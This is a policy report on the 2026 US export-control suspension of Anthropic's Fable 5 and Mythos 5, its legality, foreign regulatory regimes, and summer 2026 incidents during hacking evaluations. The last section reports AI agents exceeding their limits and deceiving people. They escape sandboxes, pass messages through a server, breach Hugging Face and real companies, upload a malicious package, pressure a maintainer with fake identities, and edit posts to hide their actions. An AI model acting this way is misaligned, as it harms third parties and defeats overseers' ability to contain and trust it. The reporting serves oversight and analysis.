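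In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls against a specific frontier model.

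The order also stopped Glasswing partners from using Mythos 5 for defence. A weakness in Fable's safeguards does not obviously justify this, since Mythos had fewer safeguards to bypass and only vetted users. Officials may also have been concerned about who those users were. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the government thought some organisations with access to Mythos, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company, were too closely linked to China.

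Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and its co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick, according to Fortune (2026). On June 26 Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, to use Mythos 5 again, and their foreign employees could use it too. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Anthropic was still negotiating to restore its other partners' access to Mythos 5, including partners abroad.

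### What Anthropic agreed to

The two sides negotiated in private, which makes it hard to tell the government's conditions from Anthropic's voluntary promises. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's June 26 letter as saying that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without further detail. When he lifted the controls, Lutnick wrote that officials had been ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026), a term that could cover much more than cybersecurity.

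The clearest change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to major new models and their safeguards, and to tell them quickly about serious bypasses of those safeguards. It offered staff and computing power for joint research and said it would work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but by promising early access, Anthropic publicly committed to much of what Trump's executive order of June 2 only invites developers to do.

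Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to rate how serious a bypass is. The proposed scale rates how far a bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can discover it. The June bypass would probably score low on this scale, so Anthropic stands to benefit from it. Still, officials had no agreed standard for when a bypass justified intervention, and almost every model has some weakness of this kind. Anthropic doubts that any developer can make a model immune to bypasses.

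### Whether using a model counts as an export

The order probably rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department controls exports of dual-use technology. Companies can usually check published rules to see whether they need a licence. With an is-informed letter, the department instead privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a stated activity, and the requirement applies at once. Just Security notes that the department had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

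The act's rules also define "export" more broadly than its everyday meaning. If an engineer in California shows controlled designs to a Chinese colleague there, the law may treat this as an export to China, which lawyers call a deemed export. Because of this rule, an order about exports could affect people who never left the United States, although permanent residents are exempt.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the order stretched these rules. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code, but a person who types a question into Fable sees only the answer, never the weights or the code. The department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Lutnick also cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from specific countries, including China,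 Russia and Venezuela, but he restricted the citizens of every foreign country.

He also cited the act's provision on emerging technologies. In a June 18 letter, published as the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties asked whether he had followed the consultation and public-notice process that the provision requires. In January, the House had also passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled technology remotely, which suggests that existing law did not already cover them.

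*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers the best defence of the order's legality. It finds the legal basis plausible, although Rozenshtein had filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. A model's weights are clearly technology, so the department could stop foreign employees from handling them. The rules also cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include a model's answer that helps someone build a hacking tool. If Fable's safeguards could not reliably block such answers, officials could try to justify banning all foreign access as a precaution.

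The department could also argue that access lets foreign laboratories distil the model. Harvard Law Review doubts this would succeed, because the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs even though engineers can often reconstruct source code from them with effort. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents a simpler defence, that the department has very broad authority and acted cautiously by stopping access first and settling the technical dispute later.

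The legal case for the order is therefore strongest for employees who handle the weights and weakest for ordinary users, who made up nearly everyone affected. The department might have had a stronger case if it had kept the 2025 diffusion rule. Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23, but the department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never rule on it.

### How the order worked as an emergency power

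The government issued a binding order about a day after Amazon's warning, and Anthropic disabled the models that night. Controlling intrusion software took eight years, which suggests that ordinary rule-making could not have worked this quickly. The speed also depended on Anthropic holding the weights, since an order could not have recalled an open-weight model.

Officials could have explained far more without giving attackers useful details. Anthropic's customers learned of the suspected bypass from the company. Sacks, the former White House adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. In his account, the order was a reluctant last resort. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated the bypass, that it could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

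Anthropic disputes how serious the bypass was. It reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had every reason to play the problem down. But it also says that CAISI, the government's own tester, tested both the old safeguards, which had supposedly failed, and the new ones, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government did not publish test results that would let outsiders check either account.

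Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the process before a House committee in July, saying the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessments were CAISI's job. He also confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but is-informed letters do not need their approval, so Commerce could withdraw a product used around the world on its own.

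Anthropic had about a day at most to reply, and it says the government gave it only verbal evidence. If Sacks is right, officials asked the company to act before imposing the controls, and Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cites reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross spoke to Amodei by phone. The letter explained how to apply for a licence but set no end date. Unlike the 15-day emergency orders for the power grid, it needed no renewal, so Lutnick could keep the controls for 18 days without having to justify doing so.

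In an August letter, five senators asked the administration what notice and right of appeal a company would get in future. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated bypass from an unacceptable danger, and how they would treat developers of similar models consistently (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

The order does badly on consistency. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. If Anthropic's tests were right, foreigners lost access to Fable but could get the same help from competing models. However, Fable shared its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as better at hacking than any other model, so a more thorough bypass of Fable's safeguards might have exposed much more than a bypass of GPT-5.5's would. OpenAI also limited a release after talks with the administration,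 offering GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved. But those limits applied from the start, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw a product that customers had already built into their work.

### Whether officials were punishing a critic

Many people suspected that the June order was a continuation of the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth encouraged this suspicion by celebrating the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out. Kahn quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". Others thought the company had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were.

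The evidence that the government was punishing Anthropic is much stronger for February than for June. Lin found unlawful retaliation after reviewing the government's records, although the appeals court rejected that explanation for the FASCSA designation. In June the warning came from Amazon, a major Anthropic investor with no obvious gain from the shutdown. A different department issued the order and lifted the controls within three weeks. These facts make simple retaliation less likely. But officials published no standard and gave no written reasons, so they could not show that they would have treated a friendlier company the same way.

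This is a serious objection to giving officials wide discretion over AI developers, and a statute would only partly answer it. The FASCSA statute requires officials to notify the company and let it respond. Hegseth still used it against an American supplier that had refused his terms, and two of three judges agreed that he could. A law on dangerous models could be used the same way unless it defined the danger narrowly and required evidence from someone other than the official who gives the order.

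Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had argued for this power only days before the June order, and wanted it to include third-party assessments and protection against political favouritism. The company would benefit from rules that also bound its rivals, but officials could use the power against its own models. The five senators also called for a statutory framework, and from July members of Congress introduced bills that would allow emergency orders for AI.

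Kessler was less keen on new rules. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that he described the June restrictions as a step towards objective standards for the whole government. But he also told the House committee that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in Trump's executive order. The order's review is still formally voluntary, but a developer that skips it now has reason to fear a letter like the one Anthropic received.

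## Foreign customers and other governments' rules, 2025 to 2026

The June order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from customers in every country, most of whom were not involved in the dispute between Anthropic and the US government. It became the standard example of how oversight can damage cross-border market access, the ability to sell models abroad or buy them from abroad. If one government can cut off all foreign access to a model overnight, foreign buyers may choose open-weight models or ones developed in their own countries instead, and American developers would lose sales and influence.

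### Whether foreign buyers turned away

European politicians reacted within days. In *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, Shamir (2026) lists Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands among those calling for AI sovereignty, roughly the ability to use AI without depending on another country's permission. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes a European Commission spokesperson as saying that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". More than 100 senior cyber experts from the United States and allied countries signed an open letter asking the US government to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

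Businesses had reason to worry too. In *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be*, Birchall (2026) reports that Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers, and that its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in a year. Some companies may not have known they depended on the models. Greenberg Traurig advised clients to search their systems for sales platforms and coding tools that sent requests to Fable 5 in the background.

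There is little evidence that buyers then changed what they bought. Reuters' *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk* is the most useful account, based on interviews at a Paris technology fair shortly after the order. Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French software company ChapsVision all said they already used a mix of American, Chinese and European models. Siemens used DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. The order may have sped up this diversification but did not start it, and Reuters named no company that had dropped an American supplier. Rising usage fees were also pushing companies to adapt, so a later move to cheap open-weight models would be hard to attribute to the order.

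Changes in government procurement are no clearer. The German Marshall Fund points to France's domestic intelligence agency, which announced in June that it would replace the American company Palantir with ChapsVision, and to a similar change in Germany. These contracts are for data analysis, and the agencies probably began looking for new suppliers long before June 12. ChapsVision also told Reuters that it uses models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so switching to a European supplier does not necessarily end dependence on American AI.

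Banks have said little to settle the matter. In October, The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reported that nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks were using generative AI, but not whose models they used. In a survey by CUDO Compute, a cloud company, 46% of British organisations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in home markets, while 43% put cost and performance ahead of sovereignty. Neither that survey nor Anthropic's revenue figure covers the months after the order, so lost sales are still only a prediction.

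Buyers may have stayed partly because they had few good alternatives. Birchall notes that France's Mistral, the leading European developer, still trails its American rivals. Octave Klaba, who runs the French cloud company OVHcloud, told Reuters that European open models were "not impressive" and that only Chinese ones were left. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does. That is more plausible for everyday programming than for security work, since Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models in the joint UK and US test. But no government can remotely switch off a model on a company's own servers, so a utility could reasonably keep a Chinese one as a backup and continue buying an American model for harder work.

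Some Europeans thought the talk of a cut-off was exaggerated. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that officials probably did not set out to exclude Europe and used export law because it was the only tool immediately available. The models became unavailable in the United States too. The argument was fair on June 12 but weaker two weeks later, when American institutions regained access to Mythos 5 and foreign partners did not.

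Selling such a model to anyone who can pay is also risky, because a front company for a foreign intelligence service would get the same working attacks as a bank's security team. A lost sale hurts the developer, but the victims of a customer's misuse had no say in the decision to sell. Even the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts that safety may justify restricting access, though it objects that the companies and foreign governments making these decisions often don't explain their criteria.

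This argument supports screening individual buyers much better than it supports a ban on foreigners. Allied countries run the same browsers and operating systems as the United States, so a flaw that a German partner finds may be fixed for American users as well. Nationality is also weak evidence of whether someone is a criminal. A government that published its criteria and gave notice before withdrawing access could block most dangerous customers while losing less trust than a ban would.

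### The European Union's duties for advanced models

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, including foreign developers. It treats a model as posing "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, so it can cover efficient models, such as o1-mini, that a compute test would miss.

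The developer must test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and reduce any systemic risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyber offence as one of the risks. Unlike Trump's framework, the AI Act also applies these duties to open-weight models, but it does not require a developer to get approval before release.

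The duties apply once a developer makes a model available in the EU, whether as a download, through a cloud service or inside another product. A foreign developer must first appoint a representative in the EU. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces the law, which requires the representative to resign and tell the authorities why if it believes the developer is breaking the rules.

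Most large developers comply through a voluntary code of practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators assume companies that follow the code are meeting their duties, which reduces the paperwork. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one relevant to hacking. Meta did not sign, but the law still binds it. The code also calls for qualified outside evaluators and lists staged access as a possible safety measure, so a programme like Project Glasswing fits within it.

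The act's timetable has several dates:

- Developers have had to meet these duties since August 2, 2025.
- The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026.
- Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

A separate set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, delays the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the delay does not directly affect the office's powers over general-purpose models.

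The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can evaluate a model when the developer's information is insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can ask for access to the model and its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing. Each request must state its legal basis, the reasons for it, a deadline and the fine for refusing. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic less explanation than this in June, when the company had to shut off a product entirely.

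Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses can be liable for a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission needs an evaluation showing serious concern before it demands that a developer reduce a systemic risk. The article does not clearly set the same condition for withdrawing a model, so in principle the Commission could act quickly in an emergency.

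*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, calls technical dialogue the Commission's "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The Commission also has few people to use those powers. In July its AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in safety, and the Commission had asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. A report cited by Lawfare recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030.

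Political pressure may matter as much as staffing. Soares recounts that after Brussels announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. Withdrawing an American frontier model from the European market would provoke a much larger dispute. The Commission would need strong evidence to risk that, and might still hesitate.

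A developer can also avoid the act by withholding a model from Europe. The law firm CMS, in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, doubts whether the act covers a model that its developer blocks in the EU but someone elsewhere uses to hack European systems. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) thinks existing law mostly covers the problem because it already binds foreign developers that sell in Europe. Both can be right, but the gap CMS describes is serious because attackers do not need to be in the EU.

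### How European authorities got access to Mythos

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited five months to test a Mythos model. In May, after Anthropic's April announcement, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission asking for ENISA to get access. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but it declined, citing short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI had meanwhile offered the Commission access to its own new model.

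Anthropic told the Commission at the end of May that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to agree on terms. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* cites reports that the terms included how much access Anthropic would get to EU systems when European bodies used the model. The US order blocked foreign access in June, which probably explains part of the delay.

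In September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA got Astra within about a week of its release. But Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that it did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Nobody has said which safeguards were switched on in the version it received.

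The evidence is weak for The Next Web's claim that this is an early example of the AI Act at work. Two months before the Commission could enforce the act, Anthropic agreed to give access through its own partner programme. The Commission has not said whether the prospect of enforcement helped. ENISA received Astra after its release, so ENISA's tests could not have influenced the decision to release it.

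The Commission's action plan is meant to make access less dependent on bargaining. By the end of 2026, the Commission and ENISA are due to write a blueprint with criteria for which public bodies, infrastructure operators, security companies and researchers should get restricted models. The blueprint would also set security conditions and explain what to do if a developer or a foreign government withdraws access. The plan raises the possibility of European countries buying access jointly, which might give small operators more bargaining power. However, The Record points out that the plan has no legal force, and the Commission says the blueprint will put no new obligations on developers. A European hospital would know whether it met the criteria, but a developer could still refuse to give it access.

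The plan also calls for an EU centre in 2027 to evaluate models, including their cyber abilities, because most leading third-party evaluators are based outside the EU. Until then, Europe will rely heavily on foreign evaluators to test models developed abroad.

### British testing without a law behind it

Britain got access earlier than the EU did, even though its legal powers are much weaker. AISI works under agreements with developers and has no power of its own to demand a model or stop a release. Developers cooperate partly because AISI's testers are good and can tell them things they did not know about their own models.

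The arrangement depends on the goodwill of companies and the US government. When the White House asked in September for American officials to test models first, Britain had no statutory right to testing. The Labour government had promised in July 2024 to put requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it repeatedly postponed the legislation. Even a statutory right would not guarantee early access, because Britain could make testing a condition of sale in the country but could not easily force an American company to hand over an unreleased model.

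In November 2025, British ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would let regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services such as energy, water and health. An AI developer could be designated if those services came to depend on it. But the bill's test, like the American definition of critical infrastructure, concerns disruption, so it is poorly suited to models used for attacks.

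### Critical suppliers to banks

Financial regulators may have a quicker way to oversee AI companies, because Britain and the EU already let them oversee outside technology suppliers. When Mythos Preview appeared in April, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury held urgent talks with the National Cyber Security Centre and planned briefings for banks, insurers and exchanges. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* notes that the regulators started these talks themselves and that Anthropic had no legal duty to take part.

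That could change if the Treasury designated Anthropic a "critical third party". The Treasury can designate a supplier, including a foreign one, if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Regulators can then demand information, investigate, require incident reports and give the supplier directions. As a penalty, they can restrict the services it sells to financial firms. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated anyone, and in January 2026 a parliamentary committee urged it to use the power for AI and cloud companies.

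The EU's counterpart is the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. European financial authorities designate suppliers for oversight based on how many important institutions rely on them and how hard they would be to replace. In November 2025 the authorities named 19, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses but no specialist frontier AI developer. The authorities can demand information from these suppliers, inspect their premises and make recommendations. If a supplier ignores the risks identified, national supervisors can, as a last resort, require a bank to stop using it. Banks in the EU can keep using a designated foreign supplier only if it has a subsidiary there.

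European supervisors may therefore already have some insight into how banks use Anthropic's models. Digital Watch reports that Anthropic planned to offer Mythos Preview to programme participants through all three cloud companies. A supervisor examining one of these companies could ask what would happen to its banking customers if a model became unavailable overnight, as Fable 5 did.

This kind of oversight is well suited to the risk of a sudden shutdown. Regulators could check whether a bank has a backup for Claude, but they could not use these rules to stop Anthropic from selling a hacking model to a customer outside finance.

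### China's draft export controls

China proposed its own export controls on October 16, 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas. The draft does not cover foreigners' use of a model through a website, an app or a programming interface.

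Technology already made public through open-source releases or research papers is exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

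China's draft would impose some control over models that leave the country but would not restrict remote use. This is nearly the reverse of American policy, which cut off remote use in June but did not restrict open-weight models.

This weakens the case for Chinese models as a safe alternative to American ones. A company that has downloaded Qwen can keep running it whatever Beijing decides. But it has no guarantee of getting the next version, and an old model loses much of its value for security work as attackers get better ones. Using models from several countries, as Siemens does, protects a company better than replacing an American supplier with a Chinese one.

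China has had binding rules for public AI services since 2023. Regulators can inspect a service and require its provider to explain its training data and algorithms, and some services need a security assessment. The rules also apply to foreign services offered to the public in mainland China, and the authorities can have violators blocked. They do not apply to models that companies develop but do not offer to the public, so they would not necessarily cover a restricted model like Mythos Preview.

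### What each government can demand

| Regime | Who can demand information? | Who can stop a model? | Does it bind foreign developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, including access for tests | The Commission can require withdrawal from the EU market | Yes, if they make the model available in the EU |
| EU financial-supplier rules | European financial authorities, from designated suppliers | National supervisors can make financial firms stop using a supplier | Yes, once designated |
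| UK model testing | Nobody; AISI relies on agreements | Nobody under these agreements | No |
| UK financial-supplier rules | Financial regulators, from designated suppliers | Regulators can restrict services to financial firms | Yes, once designated |
| China's 2023 rules on AI services | Chinese regulators, from public services | Regulators can suspend or block a service in China | Yes, if they serve the public in mainland China |
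| China's draft export controls | The commerce ministry, from exporters | The ministry can refuse an export licence | Mainly aimed at technology leaving China |

European and British authorities can keep a model out of some or all of their markets, but they cannot overrule an American export order or make an American company supply a model. To secure access, their customers need agreements with Washington. The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over access before they become emergencies. It argues that existing export-control groups are too large and slow, and the history of the Wassenaar controls on hacking tools supports that view.

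The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI asked G7 leaders in June for an American-led coalition with binding safety standards and rules on access to advanced models. This would suit their companies, which could sell to approved foreign customers with less fear of another sudden order. It could also help defenders in allied countries if the members agreed on notice periods and grounds for cutting off access. Washington would have to accept some limits on acting alone, and it has so far shown little sign of wanting them.

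## Summer 2026: AI agents break into live systems, and AI is proposed as a critical-infrastructure sector

Until July 2026, the debate was mostly about which customers should be able to use cyber-capable models. That month, AI companies began disclosing that models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. No customer was involved, and nobody had told the models to attack those organisations. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked President Trump to make AI the country's seventeenth critical-infrastructure sector.

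### The break-ins

All the cases arose from tests of how well models can hack. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks without a person directing each step. Testers usually turn off the safeguards that make a released model refuse dangerous requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. They usually run the tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model away from real systems.

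| Organisation | How the agents reached the internet | How the attacks came to light | Known targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They exploited flaws in OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face noticed within days, before OpenAI did | Hugging Face, and accounts on four other services |
| Anthropic | A testing partner's setup had left access open by mistake | Anthropic searched old test records | Three organisations in the first three cases, and other outside systems in the fourth |
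| Meta | The same partner had made a similar mistake | Meta confirmed the attack after a press report | One unnamed company |
| UK AISI | AISI had deliberately allowed access | AISI's security team saw unusual traffic | Open-source programmers, with no known harm |

The OpenAI case was the largest. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to a research model that the company never meant to release. Its agents could install software through an internal server but were not supposed to reach the internet. In May, during training, agents began leaving files on that server for one another, and on May 26 one used the server to get online. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. But when the agents' activity knocked out the server in early July, the leaders handling the outage did not know that agents had been communicating through it. Engineers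 rebuilt the server, the tests resumed, and by July 8 the agents were online again.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Their discussions with one another were mostly about the 198 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. Some agents looked for answers online and guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might store them. They found login credentials left exposed on the web and zero-days in Hugging Face's software, and used both to run code on dozens of its servers. They took a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed, but continued because they expected the scoring system to check how they had found the answers. OpenAI's version did not check this.

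Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on July 16, before the company knew whose model was responsible. Hugging Face had found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers the public, and had reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19. By the end of that day's intrusion, agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events on July 20, told Hugging Face, and announced its involvement the next day. The announcement was OpenAI's second disclosure in two days. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company had just described how another pre-release model escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI (2026) later added that the models in the Hugging Face attack had entered four accounts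 on other services, using credentials they found online.

OpenAI had software that scans a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is plausible but generous, because OpenAI made it after learning what to look for.

The announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three break-ins within two days of starting, the earliest from April. In August, the company discovered that it had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

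The same firm, Irregular, built the environments for all four of these tests. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. The models then behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and user data, deleted records, and continued after recognising that the company was real.
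- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a booby-trapped package to PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it in about an hour. The model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
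- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to find a way to abort its task.

Anthropic told the first three victims on July 27, three days after it found the break-ins. The two it could reach had not noticed anything. In those three cases the models mostly used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords, so an ordinary criminal could have got in too.

In July, Anthropic called the cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude had apparently taken the real internet for part of the exercise. By September, after learning more, the company had concluded that the models were misaligned, meaning they behaved in ways it did not want and had tried to train out. The models had explained away evidence that the targets were real and had been willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. When researchers replayed the Mythos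 5 case with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A regulator relying on the July account would have blamed the network settings for a problem with the model.

Much less is known about Meta's case. Shepparton News quotes Meta's statement that the model exploited a flaw in a third-party service after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) dates the announcement to August 5. The next day, *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Meta was still investigating and planned to publish more once it had established the facts.

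### The British test of Mythos 5

In late July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem, though no network was misconfigured. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a simulated hacking exercise using seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations that went beyond the exercise. Agents running Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

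In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and shut down every run within about an hour. It found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

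Anthropic was somewhat reassured that in its own four cases, Claude never worked with other agents or hid what it had done. The British case weakens that reassurance, because Mythos 5 tried to hide what it had done and left public messages that later agents found and used.

AISI was not yet certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, which may have pushed it towards riskier methods. But the faulty prompt does not fully explain the behaviour, because the agent acted the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

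Newer models may be less likely to take harmful actions. In a simulated exercise based on its own incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result is weak evidence of how they would behave toward a real target.

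### Hazards inside the developer

Nearly all the controls companies and officials had tried by then concerned who could use a model. Anthropic chose partners for Project Glasswing, Trump's executive order set up a review before those partners received a model, and the Commerce Department cut off foreign users. None of these would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the main model involved had no outside users and was never going to have any. AISI said harm may now come from capable agents in internal research as well as from people who misuse public models.

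This strengthens one part of the comparison with other hazardous industries, where safety rules can apply even if nothing is sold. A nuclear licence covers the running of a reactor, and a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens has to contain them. Security standards for AI developers would similarly have to require them to contain their models as well as protect them from theft. Resident examiners seem the best suited of the existing oversight tools to this, because they could have asked in early June why agents in a sealed environment were reaching the internet.

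There is good evidence that customers face a much lower risk of such incidents. The tests were unusual because the safeguards were off, some tasks were impossible, and Anthropic's instructions were false. OpenAI found that its ordinary ChatGPT setup could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in such tests, and Anthropic thinks its own incidents would not have happened if the sandboxes had been sealed. The evidence is less reassuring about developers, who have to keep testing dangerous abilities and will do so with stronger models. OpenAI's agents also first got online during training, before the ExploitGym tests that led them to Hugging Face.

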